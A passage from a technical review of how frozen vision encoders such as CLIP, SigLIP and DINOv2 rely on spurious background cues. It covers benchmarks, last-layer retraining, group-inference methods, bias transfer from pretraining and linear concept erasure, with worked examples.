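and leave the spurious coordinate unchanged. With 95% of backgrounds matching, linear discriminant analysis gives the core coordinate a weight of $c$ and the spurious one a weight of 1.02, as before. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds is then

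$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c^2 - 2.05}{\sqrt{c^2 + 1.05}}\right).$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if every training image has a matching background, which raises the spurious weight to 2.

| Core strength $c$ | Accuracy, matching | Accuracy, mismatched | Average accuracy | Accuracy, mismatched, with no exceptions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 23.2% | 94.6% | 9.0% |
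| 1.5 | 99.1% | 54.5% | 96.9% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 80.8% | 98.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 91.7% |

When 95% of backgrounds match, strengthening the core coordinate reduces the group gap from 71 points to about 1. But the spurious weight doesn't change, and an attribute probe would still predict the background with 97.7% accuracy.

The background matters again when a bird is hard to see. Suppose we test the classifier trained at $c = 3$ on half-hidden birds whose core coordinate has a strength of only 1. It gets 94% of them right on matching backgrounds and 62% on mismatched ones. A classifier that ignored the background would get 84% right on both.

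Zaazou and Thomas removed the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, so that bird type always matched background. With the usual 95% correlation between the two, linear probes on frozen embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2. Without exceptions, the scores fell to 24.5% and 21.9%, so SigLIP 2's advantage disappeared. Four versions of CLIP with different pretraining data all scored between 19% and 23% when trained without exceptions. Both encoders' zero-shot scores were about 51%.

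Large encoders probably represent the core feature in Waterbirds, the bird itself, unusually well. Izmailov and colleagues point out that their ConvNeXt was trained on ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. Training that encoder further on Waterbirds raised its score only from 94% to 94.3%. Across their encoders, such training had no consistent effect on how easily the background could be predicted. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well an encoder learns features.

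DINOv3's embeddings also distinguish birds well. Siméoni and colleagues report that a linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter model identifies the 200 species in CUB, the dataset that supplied the birds in Waterbirds, with 92.4% accuracy. A bird's species determines whether it is a waterbird. But the CUB photographs have their original backgrounds, so habitat may account for part of that accuracy.

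An encoder that does well on Waterbirds may do worse on other datasets. The frozen DINOv2 that Aniraj and colleagues tested scored 88.5% on Waterbirds but 72.6% on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs. They also report that on ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, DINOv2 lost 6.0 points of accuracy when a random background replaced one typical of the object's class. A vision transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet labels lost 4.6 points.

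### Real animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset to test CLIP on real photographs (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then used a small CLIP model to classify the photographs zero-shot into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its accuracy on an animal differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the best background in an easy group and those with the worst in a hard group. The final dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Accuracy on polar bears, for example, fell from 97.6% on snow to 70.9% on grass.

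The table lists selected results. The odds ratio, calculated here from the published accuracies, is the odds of a correct answer on easy photographs divided by the odds on hard ones.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
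| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and better data reduce the drop, but more data alone does not. For ViT-L/14, the drop was 17.6 points with LAION-400M and still 16.0 with the larger LAION-2B. It was 9.4 with DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B but more strictly filtered.

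However, a drop measured in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. From the smallest to the largest LAION-2B encoder in the table, the drop nearly halved, but the odds ratio fell only from 2.4 to 2.1. Most of the improvement on hard photographs therefore came with a general improvement in recognising animals, much as in the two-feature example. This general improvement does not explain the whole reduction, and Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they account for accuracy on the easy photographs.

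The ImageNet classifier's smaller drop doesn't show that training on labels makes an encoder more robust. The researchers chose the photographs based on CLIP's accuracy, and this selection tends to exaggerate CLIP's drop. The ImageNet classifier had also trained on labelled examples of these animals, whereas the CLIP classifiers used only the animals' names.

The background may not explain the whole drop either. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked for the part of each image that led CLIP ViT-B/16 to its answer. They grouped similar patches, blocked one group at a time from contributing to the image's embedding, and measured how much the embedding's similarity to the predicted class name fell. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal.

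CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a difference of 14.5 points. Only 6.2% of the mistakes on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones were background-driven. These mistakes affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they account for 1.4 points of the difference. Most of the mistakes were confusions between similar-looking classes. The two groups can also differ in more than background. For example, the flamingos differ in pose.

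This method probably understates the influence of backgrounds. When two animals look alike, a small contribution from the background can decide CLIP's answer even if most of the similarity comes from the animal. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also found that background is not the only cause of the gaps between common and unusual backgrounds. For two large CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10 and 6 points even with a method that separates objects from their surroundings.

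### Newer encoders in unfamiliar settings

Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled dataset, COVAR, with an image-editing model that placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. They tested 18 CLIP-type encoders as zero-shot classifiers. The last column of the table multiplies each encoder's error rate by the share of its errors driven by the background.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
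|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B, 378 pixels) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (384 pixels) | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |

The larger LAION-2B encoder was slightly more accurate than the smaller one but made background-driven errors just as often. The SigLIP 2 encoders were more accurate than the older SigLIP but made no fewer of these errors. For many encoders, shrinking the object roughly doubled the background-driven share of errors. For CLIP ViT-L/14, it rose from 16.9% to 35.5%. The two-feature example predicts this increase when the core feature becomes weaker.

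Other objects in the picture can act as cues too. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared how well models recognised objects in typical and atypical company. To measure how typical a pair of objects is, they used normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\!\big[p(i,j)/(p(i)\,p(j))\big]}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of images that contain object $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share that contain both. The measure is 0 when two objects occur independently and 1 when they always occur together. If each of two objects appears in 1% of images and both appear in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and their NPMI is 0.33.

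On photographs from MS-COCO, models from five families scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when the other objects in the photograph were atypical. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

Changing the encoder may leave the same classes at risk. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared the accuracy of 89 models on images where a class's usual spurious cues were strong and on images where they were weak. Different models often had large accuracy gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

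### Size and robustness in pathology

In pathology, too, larger encoders stop helping beyond a certain size. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) trained linear probes on embeddings from twelve frozen pathology encoders and two ResNets. They altered the test patches in eleven ways, including stain changes, noise and image compression. At each strength, they searched for the most damaging alteration, then averaged the probe's AUROC over all strengths.

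The pathology encoders generally withstood these changes better than the ResNets, but the correlation between an encoder's size and its score was only 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the dataset. Scores rose modestly up to about 300 to 600 million parameters and then levelled off. In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues evaluated the probes on clusters of patches unlike those used for training, and the correlation with size was 0.22, which was not statistically significant.

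The encoders also differ in training data and method, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of encoder size. Nor does it test reliance on spurious cues, because stain and compression were not made to correlate with the class in the training data. Phikon-v2 was among the encoders that best withstood the alterations, yet the hospital influences most of its lymph-node embeddings more than the tissue type does.

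## Can a differently trained classifier ignore the cue?

Training a linear classifier on groups of equal size can stop it from using the background, even though the embedding is unchanged and still encodes the background. Remedies of this kind need enough images in which the cue and the class disagree, and some way to identify those images.

### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on the usual unbalanced data, discarded its final layer and fitted a new one to balanced images. The new layer takes four steps:

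1. Take validation images, which the network has not trained on, and sort them into groups. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
2. Compute the embeddings and rescale each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss and sets many weights to exactly zero.
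4. Repeat this ten times with new random draws and average the ten weight vectors.

They chose the penalty strength by fitting the classifier to half of the validation images and comparing worst-group accuracies on the other half.

The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each draw contains 532, far fewer than the 2,048 coordinates of the embedding. Many weight vectors would fit so few images perfectly, and the penalty favours those that use few coordinates. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging mattered more on CelebA, where using the average of three fits instead of a single fit raised accuracy from 85.1% to 88.6%.

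The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training set.

| Encoder | Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further on the dataset | original | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 |
| Trained further on the dataset | retrained | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| Trained further without the rare groups | original | 31.9 / 96.0 | 21.7 / 95.2 |
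| Trained further without the rare groups | retrained | 89.9 / 94.3 | 89.0 / 91.6 |
| Frozen after ImageNet | new | 88.7 / 89.7 | 73.1 / 80.9 |

Retraining the final layer did about as well as group DRO, which reached 91.4% and 88.9% accuracy on the worst groups in the two datasets but needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each dataset because the classifier stopped using a cue that helps on most images.

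The encoder in the fourth row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained its final layer on a balanced subset of the training set, which on Waterbirds has only 56 images per group. The exceptions were therefore needed only to train the final layer. On CelebA, an encoder that had already trained on the blond men did worse, at 80.7%, when its final layer was retrained on those same images. It had probably fitted them so closely that their embeddings no longer resembled those of new blond men. A frozen encoder avoids this problem because it has not been trained on the task's labels.

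With the frozen encoder, the most relevant case here, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 1 point below average accuracy. Both figures were much lower on CelebA, so the problem there was partly that the embedding represented hair colour poorly.

Two further tests suggest why retraining works on Waterbirds. A network trained with a perfect correlation between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the same birds appeared on plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds but also relied on the background. For a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images, the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two contributions add up, a new set of weights can reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

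### When the rare groups are tiny

Far fewer exceptions may be available in practice. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several corrections on training sets of 800 images. In the versions with two rare groups, the cue matched the class in 98% of images, so each rare group had eight images. They retrained the final layer on eight images per group, 32 in total.

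The gains were mostly small. On hair colour in CelebA, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. Retraining worked better on microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the cue is the follicle's size and the class is its stage of growth. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 48.1% to 70.8%, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

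This is weak evidence against the method of Kirichenko and colleagues. Their method fits new final layers with an L1 penalty and averages them, whereas Delzer and Bender adjusted the existing final layer without a penalty. They also reused images from the network's own training set, to give every method the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. A new classifier on a frozen encoder would not start with a loss that low.

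Their warning about tuning does apply here. The validation sets had two images per rare group, so measured accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right on 75% of a group would score 100% on two images 56% of the time, 50% about 38% of the time, and 0% about 6% of the time. These scores are too noisy for choosing a penalty or a stopping point reliably.

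### Finding the exceptions from a classifier's errors

Group labels are often missing altogether. Most methods that do without them start from a classifier that relies heavily on the cue and treat its mistakes as probable exceptions. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how well this should work with two classes. Let the cue match the class in a fraction $\rho$ of images, and let the classifier follow the cue on all but a fraction $\epsilon$. The share of exceptions among its errors is then

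$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho) + \epsilon\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, 72% of the errors are exceptions, compared with 5% of all images. The share falls to 32% if $\epsilon$ is 0.10, and to 33% if $\epsilon$ stays at 0.02 but only 1% of images are exceptions. So the method needs a strongly biased classifier, and it becomes less precise as the exceptions get rarer.

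Errors and other signals can also point to the wrong attribute. Delzer and Bender tried to infer groups by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that had influenced each prediction. On CelebA, the clusters tended to separate images by background colour instead of gender. On tissue images, some clusters reflected a black bar that happened to appear in one class.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré used zero-shot errors to train a contrastive version of the adapter, the small network that transforms a frozen embedding. Ordinary training pulls each image towards its class name. The contrastive version also pulls images of the same class towards each other, especially those that start far apart.

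The method first classifies the training images zero-shot. For an image that CLIP gets wrong, called the anchor, it selects $P$ images of the same class that CLIP gets right. These positives probably come from a different group. It also selects the anchor's nearest neighbours among the other classes as negatives. If $f$ is the adapter, $u$ the anchor's embedding, $\mathcal{P}$ the positives, $\mathcal{M}$ the negatives and $s$ the cosine similarity, the loss is

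$$\ell(u) = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \log \frac{e^{s(f(u),f(p))/\tau}}{e^{s(f(u),f(p))/\tau} + \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} e^{s(f(u),f(m))/\tau}}.$$

The loss is small when the anchor is much more similar to each positive than to any negative. With one positive at similarity 0.5, one negative at similarity 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 3.05. Swapping the two similarities reduces it to 0.05. For a waterbird on land that CLIP mistakes for a landbird, the positives are mostly waterbirds on water and the negatives mostly landbirds on land. Training therefore teaches the adapter to rely less on the background. A second loss term keeps images close to their class names, with the images that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies repeated until they are as numerous as those it classifies correctly.

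The contrastive adapter raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification across nine benchmarks. The largest gain matches the result on Living-17, where worst-group accuracy rose from 6.0% to 62.0% with CLIP ResNet-50. That result is weak evidence about spurious cues because the groups in Living-17 are kinds of animal within a class. An ordinary adapter did better there, reaching 70.7%. The contrastive adapter was clearly better on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a cue predicts the class.

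### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zero-shot errors are a crude guide to the exceptions, since CLIP can misclassify a bird for many reasons. Zhu, Cui and colleagues, in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), make the errors more informative by hiding the class from the biased classifier. They stack the text embeddings of the class names as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and multiply every image embedding by

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z,$$

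which removes the part of the embedding that lies along those text embeddings. They then train a linear classifier on what remains. With less information about the bird available, the classifier has to depend more on the background.

In the two-feature example, a classifier that has lost the core coordinate entirely misclassifies 98% of the exceptions, compared with 77% for an ordinary one. About 70% of all errors are exceptions in both cases, so the first classifier's errors reveal more of the exceptions without being less selective. This advantage is much greater if the embedding represents birds well. With a core strength of 3, an ordinary classifier misclassifies only 1.4% of the exceptions. In practice, though, the projection removes only part of the information about the class.

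On the Waterbirds training set, Zhu and colleagues flagged 80.4% of the worst group's images, and 44.3% of all the images they flagged belonged to that group. If the group is the 56 waterbirds on land, they flagged about 102 images, of which 45 were in the group. The zero-shot errors used for contrastive adapters comprised about 167 images, of which 26 were in the group.

The next step splits each class into the images that the biased classifier got right and those it got wrong. This gives four inferred groups on Waterbirds. A new linear classifier, trained on the complete embeddings, learns one weight vector $w_g$ for each group. If $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training set, the loss for an image $x$ in group $g$ is

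$$-\log \frac{\exp(w_g\cdot x + \tau \ln \beta_g)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(w_{g'}\cdot x + \tau\ln\beta_{g'})}.$$

$\tau$ controls the strength of the correction for group size and is usually close to 1. During training, the term $\ln\beta_g$ raises the scores of large groups relative to small ones, so the weights don't have to account for group size. After training, the method drops this term and adds up the weight vectors of each class's groups.

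In the two-feature example, the ideal weight vectors for waterbirds on water and on land are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their sum is $(2, 0)$, so the background cancels out. Zhu and colleagues present the sum as the rule with the lowest possible error averaged over groups. But the lowest-error rule adds the likelihoods of a class's groups, whereas adding the weight vectors multiplies them. The two rules agree in this example but not always.

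Both parts of the method improve worst-group accuracy. With CLIP ResNet-50, leaving out the correction for group size reduced it from 84.3% to 54.4% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 29.4% on CelebA. Leaving out the projection reduced it by 3 points on Waterbirds and 21 on CelebA. Using true group labels instead of inferred ones raised it only to 86.8% and 91.5%, so the inferred groups gave most of the benefit.

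### How the methods compare

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, on frozen CLIP embeddings. The first two rows show Zhang and Ré's adaptation of last-layer retraining, which uses zero-shot errors in place of group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, discarding images | 63.9 / 91.8 | 76.9 / 92.5 | 51.9 / 95.7 | 76.3 / 92.1 |
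| Retraining, repeating images | 51.3 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |

All four are far above the ordinary linear probe on ResNet-50 embeddings, which had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% on Waterbirds. Project-Probe-Aggregate clearly beats the contrastive adapter only on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Its advantage on Waterbirds is under 1 point, but its final classifier is an ordinary linear one, which is simpler than an adapter. Improvements over zero-shot classification are harder to compare because the reported baselines differ. For CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and Zhu and colleagues 54.2%.

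All of these results depend on some group labels, because both studies used group-labelled validation images to select their models. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, including 133 of waterbirds on land, more than twice the number of such images in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should use them to fit the classifier as well as to tune it.

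Garg and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their method splits each class into easy and hard images according to whether the current classifier gets them right, trains a separate output for each part, and can then split again. It stops when the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups drops by more than sampling error would explain, which requires no group labels. The hard branches contained 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. Each prediction also includes the branch, so a user can see whether the classifier treated an image as an exception. However, the method trains the encoder further, and it may separate groups less well on frozen embeddings.

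### Training sets without exceptions

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. Garg and colleagues' formula then gives zero, because the images the biased classifier gets wrong are just difficult ones. Delzer and Bender point out that last-layer retraining and group DRO can't be used, because two of the groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are empty.

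Benchmarks can hide this limit. In the original training set of BAR, a dataset of six actions, each action has its own kind of location, such as climbing on rock walls. Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of the test images into the training set. With CLIP ResNet-50, their method's worst-group accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for an ordinary linear probe and 74.4% for zero-shot classification, which used none of the training images.

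An encoder trained from random weights may also fail to learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and in the training pictures each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. They then retrained the final layer on balanced pictures, but it could tell cars from trucks only about as well as a final layer retrained on a network that had learned from the digits alone, which was 61.4% accurate. A pretrained encoder is less prone to this problem because it has usually learned about cars and trucks from other images, even if the classifier's training data has no pictures that break the match between digit and vehicle.

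Researchers can generate images in which the cue doesn't match the class. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, another method that Delzer and Bender tested, a generative model edits each image until the classifier's prediction changes. An expert then checks whether the edit changed the true class. If it changed only the cue, the image keeps its old label and joins the training set, and the researchers retrain the final layer. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which this worked even when the cue and the class were perfectly correlated.

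In its developers' own tests, the method raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 40.6% to 67.9% when only blond men were rare. In one of the two tests on tissue images, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The tests used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert, which gave the method information that competing methods lacked. A human expert could provide the same information, but would have to judge several edited versions of every image.

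### Cues learned in pretraining

Even balanced data for the new task may not cancel a cue that the encoder learned earlier. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain one reason with a linear classifier that starts from pretrained weights $w_0$. With labels of 0 and 1, the gradient of the logistic loss on image $x_i$ is

$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

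where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of some image's vector to $w$. The total change always lies in the span of the new data, the set of all weighted sums of the vectors $x_i$. If a cue lies along a direction $v$ perpendicular to every $x_i$, then $w\cdot v$ keeps its old value $w_0\cdot v$ however long training lasts. With 500 images and 2,048 coordinates, at least 1,548 independent directions stay untouched.

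The argument applies to a model that keeps its old weights. When a practitioner fits a new final layer on a frozen encoder, the cue has to act through the encoder. Salman and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet before pretraining a ResNet-18. They then fitted new final layers for a range of other tasks, using images without the square. When they added the square to test images, the classifiers misclassified some that they had otherwise got right. The encoder had probably learned to give anything with a yellow square a more dog-like embedding, and the new classifiers relied on some of the same coordinates.

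They next put the square into the new training data at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. This fully removed the square's influence when they trained all the layers, but not when they froze the encoder. The span argument can't explain the result with the frozen encoder, because the new data contained the square.

A change to the two-feature example can. Let $a$ be $+1$ when the square is present and $-1$ when it is absent, independently of the class, and suppose that pretraining has mixed the square into the core coordinate:

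$$x_c = y + a + \varepsilon_c, \qquad x_s = 2a + \varepsilon_s.$$

Linear discriminant analysis on balanced data now gives the spurious coordinate a weight of −0.4 for every unit of core weight. This reduces the square's effect to $1 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$, a fifth of the original. Accuracy is 87% when the square points to the right class and 77% when it points to the wrong one. A larger negative weight would cancel the square completely but would add more noise from $x_s$ to the score. Training all the layers can do better by removing $a$ from $x_c$.

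This makes the result compatible with the success of last-layer retraining. In the Waterbirds network of Kirichenko and colleagues, bird and background contributed almost separately to the score, so new weights could suppress the background with little loss of accuracy. The yellow square, by contrast, had been evidence for dogs throughout pretraining. The studies also used different measures. Salman and colleagues counted the predictions that the cue flipped, and a cue can still flip some predictions when worst-group accuracy is high.

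Visible, natural cues can persist in the same way. Salman and colleagues trained an encoder to judge age from faces, using a dataset where 80% of the young people were women and 80% of the old people were men. They then froze the encoder and fitted a new final layer to faces with equal numbers of young and old. The classifier was still more likely to call men old, even when the new data included men of both ages. They report the share of men in that test as both a half and a fifth, so it is unclear how thoroughly the data were balanced. Ordinary ImageNet pretraining had a similar effect. A yellow circle resembling a tennis ball skewed the predictions of a pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier, even though CIFAR-10 has no tennis-ball class. The circle did not affect a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

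Kirichenko and colleagues found a related limit when they tried to make an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, the original ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its final layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%.

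## Can the cue be removed from the embeddings?

Retraining a classifier on balanced groups changes only that classifier. The embeddings still contain information about the background, and a new classifier trained on biased data can rely on it. Editing the embeddings once to remove this information would protect every classifier trained on them afterwards, but it is hard to do so without also removing information about the bird.

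### Deleting coordinates that respond to the background

The simplest edit is to drop some of the embedding's coordinates. Darbinyan and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds. For each coordinate, they computed a heatmap of how strongly each pixel influenced it. They then used a segmentation model to outline the birds, and scored each coordinate by the average influence of a bird pixel minus that of a background pixel. Coordinates that respond mainly to the background get a low score.

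Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring of ResNet-50's 2,048 coordinates raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Having fewer coordinates doesn't explain the gain, because the same selection worked significantly worse after the researchers rotated the embeddings at random, so that each new coordinate mixed all the old ones. Selecting coordinates also helped with a RegNetY but lowered accuracy with DINOv2. DINOv2's coordinates had more similar scores, so each of them probably responds to both bird and background.

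### Separating the bird from the background

A linear transformation might still separate the two, since linear layers can predict both from the embedding. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained a linear autoencoder, which re-encodes each embedding $z$ as three shorter vectors and then reconstructs $z$ from them. One vector, $z_y$, has to predict the type of bird, and another, $z_c$, the background. The third holds whatever else the reconstruction needs. The loss is

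$$L = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \text{CE}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert + 50\,\text{HSIC}(z_y, z_c),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss for each prediction and HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the two vectors. The last term discourages $z_y$ from containing information about the background. On the original training set it would also discourage $z_y$ from containing the bird, because bird and background are correlated there. The researchers avoided this by repeating images from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally large.

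| Input to the linear probe (ResNet-50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 coordinates that respond most to the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| Bird part, reduced to 20 directions | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| Whole embedding, balanced training images | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The fourth row uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. Reducing the original embedding in this way lowers worst-group accuracy, but the researchers suggest that it helps here because the autoencoder shrinks directions unrelated to the bird.

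Darbinyan and colleagues call the last row an upper bound, but it bounds only probes trained as theirs were, without a penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with a frozen ResNet-50 by fitting a penalised classifier to balanced validation images. The autoencoder and the retrained classifier both need group labels, so the autoencoder has no demonstrated advantage.

### Linear concept erasure

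In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) set a more exact goal. After the edit, no linear classifier should predict the attribute better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. They proved that an edit meets this goal exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute.

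The proof relies on standard losses being convex. This means that a linear classifier's average loss would not rise if we replaced each land picture's embedding with the average land embedding, and each water picture's with the average water embedding. If the two averages are identical, the classifier cannot tell them apart.

Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance. Let $\mu$ be the mean embedding, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, $\Sigma_{xa}$ their covariance with the attribute, and $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ the transformation that whitens them. Then

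$$r(x) = x - W^{-1} P\, W (x - \mu),$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in $W\Sigma_{xa}$. The formula centres and whitens the embedding, isolates the part that correlates with the attribute, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For an attribute with two values, such as land or water, LEACE deletes a single direction. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to fit the edit and only approximately for new images.

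### What erasure deletes when the data are biased

In a biased dataset, the bird also predicts the background, so erasing everything correlated with the background removes part of the bird. The two-feature example shows how much damage this can do. When 95% of backgrounds match, the covariance of the background with the core and spurious coordinates is $(0.9, 2)$. LEACE deletes this direction. The only information left for a linear classifier is the score

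$$2x_c - 0.9x_s,$$

which doesn't change when an embedding moves along $(0.9, 2)$. The score averages $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$ for a waterbird on water and $2 + 1.8 = 3.8$ for a waterbird on land, with a standard deviation of 2.19. Accuracy is therefore 54% on matching backgrounds and 96% on mismatched ones. Before the edit it was 98% and 23%, so erasure has reversed the gap.

If LEACE is fitted on balanced data, the covariance is $(0, 2)$, so LEACE deletes only the spurious coordinate and accuracy is 84% in every group. But a linear classifier trained on the same balanced data would ignore the background without any edit. Erasure is more useful when one person can balance the data but someone else will train the classifier, perhaps on biased data.

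A better encoder doesn't avoid the trap. If the core coordinate has strength $c$, accuracy on matching backgrounds after biased erasure is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\,c}{\sqrt{4+0.81\,c^2}}\right),$$

which stays below 59% however large $c$ becomes.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the problem is general. After erasure, any linear score has the same average on water pictures as on land pictures. Most water pictures show waterbirds, which should score high, so the averages can only be equal if the water background lowers the scores. The share of waterbirds among water pictures minus their share among land pictures is $\beta$, here 0.9. If the classifier separates the two kinds of bird by a distance $d$ on both backgrounds, then water must lower every bird's score by $\beta d$, whatever the length of the embedding.

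Methods that find the background with an attribute probe have a similar flaw. Iterative null-space projection trains a linear probe for the attribute, deletes the direction of the probe's weights from the embeddings, and repeats until a new probe does no better than chance. In the two-feature example, a linear discriminant for the background has weights $(0.76, 2)$. Deleting that direction leaves 59% accuracy on matching backgrounds and 95% on mismatched ones. The remaining coordinate still slightly predicts the background, so the next round deletes that coordinate too, leaving no features to classify with.

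Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a max-margin probe for an attribute uses task features if they help with the examples closest to its boundary, even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly. In experiments on text, null-space projection removed more of the task's features as the correlation between the attribute and the task label grew, and eventually left a classifier that could only guess. It could also make a classifier that had ignored the attribute depend on it.

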